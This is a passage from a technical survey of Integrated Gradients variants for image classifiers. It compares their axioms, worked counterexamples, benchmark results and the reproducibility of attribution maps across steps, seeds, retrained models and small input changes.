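For $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$ with baseline 0, the IDG attribution is 2, although the output changes by only 1. IDG also violates linearity, since doubling the model's output quadruples the attribution map.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) compares how much attribution different methods gather at each stage of the path, averaged over 100 photographs. IDG gathers most of it in a spike at the very start. IG and two methods described below, Guided IG and Blur IG, also gather most of it early. Expected Gradients gathers it almost evenly along the path, and the paper's own method, Reveal-IG, gathers most of it late.

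The finding that IG gathers most of its credit early is compatible with the large late maps of Miglani and colleagues. Murphy and Shrestha add up the absolute size of every step's contributions, including those that later cancel, whereas Miglani and colleagues measured the net contribution of each stretch of the path. The stage at which a method gathers credit also depends on how quickly it moves along its path, but this speed doesn't affect the finished map.

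Researchers disagree about which gradients to trust. Walker and colleagues show a photograph for which the gradient at $\alpha = 0.02$, when the picture is almost black, makes an excellent map by itself. Murphy and Shrestha distrust credit gathered so far from the photograph. They demonstrate the problem with a function of two inputs that has a small bump far from the point being explained. As they move the bump around the origin, the IG map changes substantially whenever the bump crosses the straight path, although nothing has changed near the input. They call this effect a shadow. Early gradients cause it, so weighting them more heavily could make it worse.

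### Moving the pixels in a different order

Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, tries to steer around steep places. It starts at the baseline and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current picture.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and add their gradients times their movements to the map.

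Guided IG satisfies completeness, as every path method does, but it tends to give low attributions by design because it moves each pixel when that pixel's gradient is small. Let $F(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The gradient is $(1+x_2,\, x_1)$, which is $(1, 0)$ at the start, so Guided IG moves $x_2$ first. The output stays at 0 while $x_2$ moves, so $x_2$ gets no attribution. Then $x_1$ moves and the output rises to 2, which makes the map $(2, 0)$. IG gives $(1.5, 0.5)$. The zero for $x_2$ is misleading, because blanking $x_2$ alone would halve the output from 2 to 1.

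The same function shows that Guided IG violates linearity. Its map is $(1,0)$ for the model $x_1$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for $x_1x_2$. These add up to $(1.5, 0.5)$, but its map for the sum of the two models is $(2,0)$.

Researchers disagree about whether Guided Integrated Gradients also violates symmetry. Sarpong and Commey write that it does, because the path depends on the gradients. Kapishnikov and colleagues claim to prove that it does not. Their formal definition moves all pixels with equally small gradients together, which keeps interchangeable pixels at equal values. A program that moves a fixed share of the pixels at each step may have to move some of these tied pixels before others.

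A path that changes some pixels long before others can pass through very unnatural images. To prevent this, Kapishnikov and colleagues can force the path back to the straight line at a number of "anchors". They needed anchors when they compared attribution maps with expert-marked regions on 165 retina photographs. Without anchors, Guided IG scored 0.619, worse than an edge detector (0.643) and far below IG (0.833). With 20 anchors, it scored 0.863.

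They also tested Guided IG on closed paths, which run from a photograph through two random points and back. They argue that each pixel's total attribution should be zero, because each path has a reverse that cancels it. Guided IG's mean squared error was at most a third of IG's on all three networks. However, a method that follows small gradients will tend to give smaller attributions, which reduces this error whether or not the method identifies the right pixels.

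*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) introduces Blur IG, which starts with a heavily blurred copy of the picture and gradually sharpens it. At each step, a pixel's credit is its gradient times the change in its value. The argument for this path is that blurring removes edges and textures without creating new ones, while adding noise or fading to a noisy baseline can create features that were not in the photograph. For one carton that the network classified as "eggnog", Blur IG highlighted the printed label, while IG and another method highlighted the top. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which supports the Blur IG map.

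Xu and colleagues' method still requires the user to choose how blurred the first picture is, although they say it removes the need to choose a baseline. Murphy and Shrestha reduced the maximum blur from the software's default of 50 pixels to 10 because the default did worse on every measure they used.

Blur IG drops IG's symmetry axiom. How a pixel changes under blurring depends on its neighbours, so two interchangeable pixels of equal brightness can get different credit. Xu and colleagues consider the axiom unsuitable for pictures because it ignores where pixels are. Each score also belongs to a position in a series of blurred pictures rather than to an original pixel. Each value in that series mixes many original pixels, so Sarpong and Commey say the attribution is no longer additive in the original pixels.

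Spectral IG, from the earlier comparison of baselines, also adds broad structure before detail. It subtracts the baseline from the picture and applies singular value decomposition, which writes each colour channel of the difference as a sum of simple patterns, $\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ measures how much of the difference a pattern accounts for. Patterns with large singular values fade in first. With the default setting, the pattern with the largest singular value fades in over the first 40% of the path, a pattern with half that value fades in between 30% and 70%, and those with the smallest values fade in over the last 40%. If every pattern faded in over the whole path, the result would be IG.

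A two-by-two picture shows what this does to individual pixels:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the score is the product of the top two pixels and the path starts from black. If the two patterns enter strictly one after the other, the first takes the top pixels to 1.17 and 0.72, and the second brings both to 1. The attributions are 0.28 and 0.72, although the two pixels are interchangeable and IG would give each 0.5. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* proves only a weaker symmetry. It shows that if rotating or reflecting a picture never changes the classifier's score, the attribution map rotates or reflects with the picture.

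Unlike in IG, the black pixel in the example could get credit despite the black baseline, because it rises to 0.45 before returning to 0. This advantage may be one reason Spectral IG does well with a zero image as its baseline, although the paper does not test this.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, prefer the path whose attributions have the largest variance, so that a few pixels get most of the credit. They call this the "Concentration Principle" and say that it makes explanations "aesthetic and sparse". Trying every order of pixels is infeasible, so their method, SAMP, chooses greedily. At each step it moves the pixels with the largest product of gradient and remaining movement, whereas Guided IG moves those with the smallest gradients.

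The greedy search can fail to find the most concentrated map. For $x_1 + x_1x_2$, SAMP moves $x_1$ first and returns $(1,1)$, which has zero variance. The opposite order gives $(2,0)$, which is the most concentrated. Zhang and colleagues justify the greedy search by treating attributions in a large image as nearly independent, which fails when two pixels matter only together. Even if the search succeeded, the principle would favor concentrated maps whether or not the network relies on only a few pixels.

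Changing the order in which the pixels vary cannot improve the three-pixel map $(1, 0.8, -0.8)$. The pixels in that function do not interact, so Guided IG and SAMP return the same map as IG.

### Dividing each step's credit differently

*IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) keeps the path but changes how it divides each step's attribution among the pixels. Suppose the gradient at one step is $(3,4)$ and the image changes by $(1,-0.5)$. IG multiplies these entry by entry to get $(3,-2)$, which sums to the change in output, 1.

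IDGI splits the movement into two parts:

$$(1,-0.5) = (0.12,\,0.16) + (0.88,\,-0.66).$$

The first part points along the gradient and produces the whole change in output. The second is at right angles to the gradient and produces none, because its contributions, $2.64$ and $-2.64$, cancel. Yang and colleagues call this second part the noise direction and discard it. The first part contributes $3\times0.12 = 0.36$ and $4\times0.16 = 0.64$, so the attribution for the step is $(0.36, 0.64)$. In general, if the output changes by $d$ and the gradient is $g$, pixel $i$ gets

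$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\,d .$$

The discarded part is not always noise. If the model is $3x_1 + 4x_2$, the second pixel's movement lowered the output by 2, but IDGI assigns that pixel $+0.64$. Because the formula squares the gradients, all pixels in a step get the sign of $d$, so the map cannot show that one pixel raised the output while another lowered it within the same step. A pixel can also get credit without moving. With the same gradient and a movement of $(\tfrac13, 0)$, the output again changes by 1, and IDGI again returns $(0.36, 0.64)$. This lets black pixels get credit from a black baseline, but it also means that, for a linear model, every picture produces the same map up to an overall factor.

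Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI gives up linearity. In the first example, it would give the models $3x_1$ and $4x_2$ the maps $(3,0)$ and $(0,-2)$, which add up to IG's answer instead of its own. It keeps completeness, but like SIGMA only because it divides up the measured change at each step, so the usual completeness check cannot reveal that there were too few steps. (Myana and colleagues also use squared gradients, but turn them into weights with a softmax function.)

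In the original tests, which used 11 classifiers and at least 33,000 photographs per classifier, IDGI improved the insertion scores of IG, Guided IG and Blur IG on every classifier. On InceptionV3, for example, it raised IG's score from 0.348 to 0.478. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the experiment on ten of the classifiers. They had to write much of the evaluation code because the published code was incomplete. IDGI raised insertion scores in 27 of 30 combinations of classifier and path. The exceptions were Blur IG on MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2, where scores fell by at most 0.007.

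Another measure plots the classifier's accuracy against the amount of information restored as the highlighted pixels are returned to a blurred picture. IDGI again worsened Blur IG's scores on those three networks, for instance from 0.617 to 0.580 on ResNet50V2, and slightly worsened IG's score on ResNet152V2. When Singhi and Kumari measured the information by structural similarity instead of compressed file size, IDGI produced small gains in these cases.

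The reproduction team suspects that the networks' residual connections, which let signals skip layers, cause the exceptions. But some of the team's figures for plain Blur IG look odd. It scored 0.039 on VGG16 and 0.256 on the very similar VGG19, whereas the original paper reported 0.192 and 0.206. A difference in the set-up could therefore also explain the exceptions. The reproduction supports the claim that IDGI usually improves the ranking of pixels, but not that it always does.

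The reproduction also found that IDGI needs more steps than plain IG. Going from 8 to 128 steps on InceptionV3 raised IDGI's insertion score by 0.224 and IG's by 0.024. IDGI's maps changed less than IG's after JPEG compression, but the comparison used the raw squared difference, which favours methods with smaller attributions.

### Whether a cleaner map is more faithful

All these repairs produce maps with less speckle, and the speckle often lies outside the object. A map with less speckle is not necessarily more faithful, because a network can rely on the background, as the COVID-19 networks did, and a map confined to the object would then be wrong.

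Kapishnikov and colleagues scored the maps in two ways on 5,000 photographs from the Open Images collection. One score measures how well each map matches regions that people marked. The other measures how quickly the network's confidence recovers as the highlighted parts of the picture are restored. With black and white baselines, Guided IG without anchors scored higher than IG on the marked regions (0.625 against 0.572) but lower on confidence recovery (0.634 against 0.694). An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, also scored higher than IG on the marked regions (0.606). With 20 anchors, Guided IG scored higher than IG on both measures.

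The more recent comparisons find that several of the tidier methods do rank pixels better than IG. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports these differences between insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet:

| Method | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| SAMP | 0.288 | 0.281 | 0.309 |
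| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

IG, Guided IG and Spectral IG started from a black image here. In the earlier comparison of baselines, IG starting from a blurred copy of the image did almost as well on ResNet-18 as Blur IG does here, so most of Blur IG's lead may come from where its path starts.

Spectral IG also came first when the experimenters retrained a network without the highest-ranked pixels, and in a test designed to prevent the shape of the removed area from revealing the class. But Blur IG beat it on photographs of pets with ResNet-18, and SAMP beat it on photographs of flowers. The paper warns that the mathematical argument for Spectral IG's path does not show that the attributions are faithful.

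A method can rank pixels well and still give inaccurate attributions. Murphy and Shrestha tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Two of their measures are differences between insertion and deletion scores, one with pixels ranked by absolute attribution and the other by positive attribution only. The third, "subset correlation" in the table, works like MuFidelity, with the logit as the score. The fourth is the share of positive attribution that falls on the object. The results are for ResNet-50.

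| Method | Absolute ranking | Positive ranking | Subset correlation | Share on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.518 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.036 | 0.579 |
| IDG | 0.177 | 0.100 | 0.021 | 0.614 |
| Blur IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.566 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.080 | 0.596 |

Blur IG has the best absolute ranking, but its subset correlation is indistinguishable from zero, given a margin of error of 0.004. IDG puts the largest share of its credit on the object, yet predicts the effect of removing pixels no better than IG. On a vision transformer, Blur IG's correlation was again lower than IG's (0.011 against 0.023). All the correlations are low, perhaps partly because pixels interact, but that doesn't explain why Blur IG does worse than IG on this measure when it ranks pixels so much better. A more likely reason is that absolute rankings ignore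 whether a pixel supports the class or counts against it.

Reveal-IG does best on the two measures that use the sign. Each point on its path is a probability distribution over pictures rather than a single picture. The path starts with pure noise and ends with the photograph plus moderate noise, and the method attributes the change in the average score. Averaging reduces the influence of any one odd picture. On ResNet-50, Reveal-IG takes 1.1 seconds, about seven times as long as IG, which takes 0.165 seconds.

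The noise at the end of the path matters a great deal. When Murphy and Shrestha reduced it almost to zero, the positive-ranking score fell from 0.234 to 0.124, and the subset correlation fell from 0.080 to 0.035, about the same as Guided IG's. Noise alone is not enough, because averaging plain gradients over noisy copies gave a correlation of about zero. Reveal-IG gets its best results when it explains the average score of many noisy copies, but its attributions then add up to the change in that average, which can differ from the score of the photograph itself.

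## The same image and model explained twice with different results

Reveal-IG averages over noisy copies, and a second run draws different noise, so it gives a slightly different map of the same photograph and network. Noise is one of several causes of such disagreement, and these causes need different remedies.

| What differs between the runs | Is the classifier the same? | What removes the difference |
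|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Yes | More steps, or a better summation rule |
| Randomly drawn baselines | Yes | Averaging over more baselines |
| Randomly drawn paths | Yes | Averaging over more paths |
| Generator that draws the path, trained again | Yes | Reusing one trained generator |
| Classifier, trained again | No | Nothing, if the two classifiers work differently |

### Too few steps

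Two people who run IG with different numbers of steps will get different maps. Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of error in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, using a curved path in place of IG's straight line. The path comes from a rectified flow, a neural network that turns random noise into pictures by gradually changing the pixel values. Running the network backwards from a photograph produces a noise image, which serves as the baseline, and running it forwards again gives the path.

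The classifier was a ResNet-18 that recognised bird species in photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with an accuracy of about 57%. Zhang and colleagues compared the sum of the attributions with the actual change in the logit:

| Steps | Average error | Error relative to the change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.483 | 19.30% |
| 20 | 0.895 | 11.65% |
| 50 | 0.411 | 5.34% |
| 100 | 0.229 | 2.98% |
| 200 | 0.101 | 1.34% |

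Judging from the paper's standard errors, these averages cover only about 58 photographs. Using twenty times as many steps cut the error by a factor of 14. For a smooth classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is at most $MV^2/(2K)$, where $K$ is the number of steps, $M$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the score and $V$ is an upper bound on the speed of the path. ResNet-18 uses ReLUs, which have kinks, so the result does not apply to it, but the measured errors still shrink roughly in proportion to $1/K$.

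A better summation rule can save steps. Zhang and colleagues take the gradient at the start of each step. On a test function made of ten sine curves, using ten times as many steps reduced the error of this rule tenfold. The midpoint rule takes the gradient at the middle of each step, and the same increase in steps reduced its error a hundredfold. For the product $x_1x_2$, the midpoint rule gives the exact attribution of one half with a single step, whereas the sum used earlier gave 0.525 with 20 steps.

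*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) instead moves the sample points. If $g(\alpha)$ is the quantity to be integrated, the error of a sum that uses the start of each step is at most about

$$\frac12\sum_i |g'(\alpha_i)|\,(\alpha_{i+1}-\alpha_i)^2 ,$$

so the method places the points closer together where the gradient changes quickly.

The table reports only errors in the total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that IG's completeness error equals the error in the summed integral. Errors in individual pixels can therefore cancel out. Take $F(x_1,x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The correct map is $(1,-1)$, but a one-step sum evaluated at the input gives $(2,-2)$. Both maps add up to 0, so the completeness error is 0 even though each attribution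 is twice its correct value.

This happens in real networks too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) calculates IG exactly by finding every point where the path enters a new linear region. The gradient is constant within each region, so one evaluation per region is enough. For $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$ with baseline 0, two evaluations give the exact answer.

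They applied this to every test image for three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They also ran ordinary IG with enough steps for the attributions to add up to approximately the change in score, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. These maps still differed from the exact ones by 25% to 45% on average. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, was more accurate with fewer samples.

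Comparing the map itself with one computed from many more steps is safer. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) makes this comparison for a related method that attributes the output to routes through the network. On images of the digit 3, the completeness error was below 1% of the change in output with only 8 steps. At 64 steps, the individual contributions differed from those at 512 steps by at most about a hundredth of their typical size, and the sets of top contributions overlapped by more than 0.9 for the vast majority of images.

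Using more steps will not fix every numerical difference. Singhi and Kumari noticed that Guided IG produced starkly different maps on a GPU and a CPU. This is probably because Guided IG moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first, so a rounding difference can change which pixels move and alter the rest of the path. They did not measure this effect.

### Randomly drawn baselines

Two runs of Expected Gradients agree only if they draw the same training images as baselines or average over enough of them. Suppose a pixel has weight 1 in a linear model and brightness 0.6, and its brightness in the training images is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its correct attribution is $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$. With a single baseline, the attribution has a standard deviation of 0.29 and is negative 40% of the time. Averaging over 100 baselines reduces the standard deviation to 0.029, and halving that would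 take 400 baselines.

Faint attributions are the least reproducible. Reporting the standard error of each pixel's attribution would show which ones are too small to trust, and this error can be calculated from the random draws already made to compute the explanation.

### Randomly drawn paths

Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution*, keep the baseline fixed and average over random paths. They argue that any single path is unreliable because a network has a huge number of linear regions, and two paths between the same images can pass through mostly different ones. Their method, SPI, draws a path for each pixel by "stick-breaking":

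1. Take a stick of length 1, which stands for the pixel's whole movement from baseline to input.
2. Break off a random share of it, then a random share of what is left, and so on.
3. Give each piece a random time between 0 and 1. At that time, the pixel moves towards its final value by the length of the piece.

The setting $\alpha$ controls the size of the pieces (it is not the position on the path). The first piece has an average length of $1/(1+\alpha)$, which is about 9% of the stick for $\alpha = 10$. When $\alpha$ is very large, the pieces are tiny and evenly spread, and the path becomes IG's straight line. Each pixel moves the whole way in one jump when $\alpha$ is very small.

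In this second case, a path for $x_1x_2$ gives either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, depending on which pixel jumps last. The average over many paths is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, but with 100 paths each attribution has a standard deviation of 0.05. Since the pixels are equally likely to jump in any order, the average approaches the Shapley value, which differs from IG for functions such as $\min(x_1,x_2)$. Averaging more paths reduces the variation between runs, but the value they converge to depends on $\alpha$.

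Jeon and colleagues also use the spread between paths in a variant called SPI-P. It treats each pixel's attributions as normally distributed and shows the probability that an attribution exceeds a threshold, set at the top 5% of the average map. For a pixel with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 gives a probability of 16%. This measures how much the attribution depends on the path, which an ordinary map does not show.

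On 50,000 ImageNet photographs classified by VGG-16, SPI scored 0.443 on insertion, where higher is better, and 0.019 on deletion, where lower is better. IG scored 0.096 and 0.036. FullGrad was close to SPI on insertion, with 0.415, but much worse on deletion, with 0.110. When Jeon and colleagues removed the top-ranked 10% of pixels from the CIFAR-10 images and retrained a classifier on what remained, its accuracy fell to 31.0% with SPI's ranking and 39.7% with IG's. These results concern how SPI ranks pixels, and the paper does not report how closely two runs of SPI agree.

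Like IG, SPI gives no attribution to pixels that match the baseline colour, because its pixels only move towards their final values. Jeon and colleagues suggest randomising the baseline as future work. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* compares averaging over baselines with averaging over paths, using equal computation. Straight lines from several Gaussian noise images performed better on every measure than stick-breaking paths from one such image, which suggests that extra baselines are a better use of computing time than extra paths.

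### Baselines sampled along the path

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) introduces PS-IG, which averages the IG maps from baselines drawn along the straight path between a starting image and the photograph. If the starting image is black, these baselines are darkened copies of the photograph.

No random drawing is necessary. A gradient at position $\alpha$ contributes to the map only if the baseline lies before $\alpha$. If $G(\alpha)$ is the probability of that, the average is

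$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

If the baselines are spread uniformly along the path, $G(\alpha)=\alpha$, so gradients near the photograph get nearly full weight and those near the black image get almost none. An ordinary sum over $m$ steps approximates the resulting attribution. For smooth models, its error shrinks like $1/m$, the same rate as for ordinary IG and faster than the $1/\sqrt m$ rate for randomly drawn baselines.

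Kamalov and colleagues also prove that PS-IG with uniform sampling has one third of IG's variance. The proof treats the gradient along the path as a fixed signal plus random noise, and assumes that the noise at any point is unrelated to the noise at every other point, however close. Weighting the noise by $\alpha$ then multiplies the variance by

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac13 .$$

But the weighting also shrinks the signal. If the signal is constant along the path, the attribution falls by half, because $\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$. The standard deviation of the noise falls only to $1/\sqrt3$, or 58%, of its former value, so the noise grows by 15% relative to the attribution. PS-IG reduces the relative noise only if enough of the signal lies near the photograph.

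The assumption that the noise is independent at each step of the path is also doubtful. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different steps tend to resemble each other. If the noise were the same all along the path, PS-IG would halve both the noise and a constant signal, leaving their ratio unchanged. Kamalov and colleagues tested the result only on three functions of three inputs and added independent noise at each step, so their tests meet the assumption by design. For one of the functions, $x_1+x_2+x_3$, the variance fell from 0.00992 to 0.00333, but the attributions must also have halved.

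A trained network has one fixed gradient at each point, so ordinary IG collects the same "noise" every time. This variance therefore does not describe two runs on the same network.

PS-IG also does not satisfy completeness. Its attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the average score along the path. For $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, the attribution is 0.25, although the input raised the score from 0 to 1. The method gives most weight to the part of the path where the score has levelled off. Miglani and colleagues found that gradients from this part rank pixels worst.

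### Training the path generator again

A trained rectified flow always produces the same path for a given photograph. But a flow trained with another random seed follows a different path back to a different noise image. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with three seeds while keeping the classifier fixed.

They also tried a repair called Reflow. It uses the trained flow to turn many noise images into pictures, then trains a new flow to connect each noise image to its picture along a straighter path.

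| | First flow | After Reflow |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between maps | 0.662 ± 0.087 | 0.882 ± 0.061 |
| SSIM between maps | 0.716 ± 0.080 | 0.911 ± 0.051 |
| Variance of each pixel | 0.0032 ± 0.0021 | 0.0010 ± 0.0008 |
| Kinetic action | 3,179 ± 296 | 3,007 ± 340 |

The improvement in agreement is large, but three seeds give only three pairs of flows to compare, and the classifier was again a small ResNet-18. The cause is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues credit the geometry of the paths, which they measure by kinetic action (the squared speed summed along the path), but this fell by only 5%, less than its spread. Reflow also changes which noise image is paired with each photograph, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this new baseline from that of the new path.

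In theory, the explanations should agree better if all the flows approach the same ideal flow. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a flow's velocities are within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal, each attribution is within $C\varepsilon$ of its ideal value, so the attributions from two such flows differ by at most $2C\varepsilon$. The constant $C$ grows exponentially with how sharply the velocities vary from place to place, and the proof assumes that the classifier's gradients vary smoothly. In a test with ten-dimensional Gaussian data, where the ideal flow is known, one round of Reflow reduced the relative error in the velocities from 0.293 to 0.003. The ideal flow for photographs is unknown, and Reflow is not guaranteed to reach it.

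Plain IG with a black baseline would score a perfect 1 on both the rank correlation and SSIM, because it has no generator to retrain. Reflow reduces the inconsistency that the generator introduced. The remaining inconsistency is worth accepting only if the generated paths improve fidelity, which is a separate question. A laboratory can make its own maps repeatable by publishing its trained flow, but another laboratory that trained its own flow would still get different maps.

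### Seeds and settings in other methods

People often cite *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) as evidence that attribution maps change with the random seed. Its seed experiments concern LIME, which hides random groups of pixels, and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a small area whose blurring removes the classifier's confidence. For Meaningful Perturbation, the supplement compares maps from seeds 1 to 4 with the map from seed 0. The paper covers seven methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, but the only path method among them is IG, which has no seed.

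LIME and Meaningful Perturbation both gave different maps with different seeds, but other settings affected the maps' average scores much more. Changing LIME's number of pixel groups varied the average insertion score 130 times as much as changing its seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, the number of search steps had 74 times as much effect as the seed. The average score over many photographs can therefore stay almost constant while individual maps change, so a doctor who looks at one map can't rely on a steady average as evidence that the map is stable.

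How much the maps vary across seeds can also depend on the classifier. Bansal and colleagues repeated their tests on networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the picture. Maps from Meaningful Perturbation were 1.22 times as similar across seeds with these networks as with ordinary ones, but LIME's maps did not become consistently more similar. The resistant networks were also less accurate, at 56% compared with 76% for ResNet-50.

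### Training the classifier again

*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) reports considerable differences between the maps of two separately trained InceptionV3 networks for every method it tried. When InceptionV3 was compared with a different type of network, SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of IG gave the least similar maps, and Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a late layer, gave the most similar ones. A follow-up, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), calls agreement between separately trained networks "repeatability" and uses it as one test of whether a map is trustworthy.

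In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that an explanation does not reflect a general strategy of the classifier if it changes when the picture is left out of the training data. They divided the images into five parts and trained five networks, each without a different part. For each picture, they compared the map from the network that had not seen it with the maps from the others. The distance $d$ between two maps is 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation.

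Their first measure, MeGe, is $1/(1+\bar d)$, where $\bar d$ is the average distance when both networks classify the picture correctly. (With this distance it cannot fall below 0.5, yet the paper reports 0.40 for plain gradients on ImageNet, so the printed definition and the results do not match.) Their other measure, ReCo, checks whether maps differ more when only one of the networks is right:

$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma}\Big[P(\text{both right}\mid d\le\gamma) + P(\text{one wrong}\mid d>\gamma) - 1\Big].$$

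A score of 1 means that some threshold $\gamma$ separates the two situations perfectly. On CIFAR-10, IG scored only 0.11 with ResNet-18, so its maps differed almost as much between two correct networks as between a correct and an incorrect one. With 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than the input does, IG scored 0.60 at a similar accuracy. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the classifier. The experiment does not show whether 1-Lipschitz networks make IG less erratic or resemble each other more.

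High agreement can also be an artefact. Fel and colleagues warn that multiplying the gradient by the input, as IG does, makes maps of the same picture look alike. Suppose a picture has two pixels, of brightness 1 and 0.1, and two networks have average gradients of $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$. With a black baseline, their IG maps are $(1, 0.2)$ and $(2, 0.1)$. Both maps rank the first pixel higher, although the networks' gradients rank the pixels in opposite orders. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) shows that IG maps retained the structure of the picture even for a network trained on random labels, whereas IG without the multiplication gave maps that looked random.

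Smoothing has a similar effect. Bansal and colleagues found that, without changing either network, SmoothGrad made the maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient maps of the attack-resistant one. They reached the same conclusion when comparing IG with the gradient multiplied by the input.

Whether disagreement is a fault depends on whether the networks work differently. If two networks compute the same function, implementation invariance requires identical maps, and any difference is an error. But retrained networks can agree on every training image and still compute different functions. Suppose two pixels are always equal in the training images. One training run might produce the model $x_1$ and another the model $x_2$. At $(1,1)$, IG returns $(1,0)$ for the first model and $(0,1)$ for the second. Both maps are right, since blanking the first pixel lowers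 the first model's score by 1 and leaves the second model's score unchanged.

In other cases, nearly identical networks get very different maps. For example, at the input $(1, 0.99)$, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ outputs 1 and $\max(x_1, 1.02x_2)$ outputs about 1.01. Blanking either pixel alone changes neither output by more than about 0.01. But IG attributes the first model's output entirely to the first pixel and the second model's output entirely to the second pixel. A reader would conclude that the models rely on different pixels, even though they respond to blanking in almost the same way.

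To test whether two maps reflect a real difference between the networks, one can blank the same groups of pixels in the image given to both and compare the drops in score. If each map predicts its own network's drops better than the other's, the difference is real. If the drops are nearly the same, the explanation has exaggerated a small difference. Neither agreement between maps nor an ordinary fidelity score can replace this test. When Fel and colleagues damaged their networks by adding noise to the weights or training on wrong labels, MuFidelity hardly changed, because a map can be faithful to a bad network.

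A doctor who uses one network needs a map that is faithful to that network, even if a retrained network would give a different map. The difference matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to learn from the maps which features indicate a disease, because a feature that only one of five equally accurate networks relies on may be an accident of training. The researcher could average the IG maps of all five networks. Because IG is linear, the result is the IG map of their average score, so it explains the combined model rather than any one of the five.

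Coarser summaries may also be more repeatable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how networks rank whole regions of the image and finds that the correlations between these rankings are stable across training seeds, even though individual maps vary.

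## Small changes to the image that change the explanation but not the prediction

A small change to the image alone can also change the map substantially, even when the output stays the same. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives all the credit to the larger input, as shown earlier. It returns $(1+\varepsilon,\,0)$ at the input $(1+\varepsilon,\,1)$ and $(0,\,1+\varepsilon)$ at $(1,\,1+\varepsilon)$, although the output is $1+\varepsilon$ at both points. Between these two points, the map moves 101 times as far as the input when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 1,001 times as far when $\varepsilon=0.001$, and this ratio grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. At $(1,1)$, IG is undefined because the gradient does not exist anywhere along the path.

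Neither map describes the function well, since setting either input to zero lowers the output by at most $\varepsilon$. The Shapley value gives $(\tfrac12+\varepsilon,\,\tfrac12)$ at the first point and $(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12+\varepsilon)$ at the second, so it moves exactly as far as the input does. This is because the Shapley value combines the function's outputs at a finite number of points, and those outputs change only slightly when the input does, whereas IG adds up gradients, which can jump even where the output is continuous.

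### Curvature and the size of the jump

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues describe the problem geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). Images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving an image along the surface doesn't change its score, but it changes the gradient's direction wherever the surface curves. The maximum change in direction depends on the surface's greatest curvature and the distance travelled along it. Two images with nearly equal pixel values can be far apart along the surface, so their gradients can differ drastically.

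For $\max(x_1,x_2)$, the "surface" is two sides of a square that meet in a corner at $(1+\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)$. The two inputs sit on either side of this corner, and the gradient turns through a right angle between them. Every ReLU in a network creates kinks of this kind, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLU by the softplus function,

$$\tfrac1\beta\ln\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right),$$

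which rounds off the kink. A small $\beta$ gives a gentle bend, a large one comes close to the original ReLU, and their limit on the change in the gradient is proportional to $\beta$.

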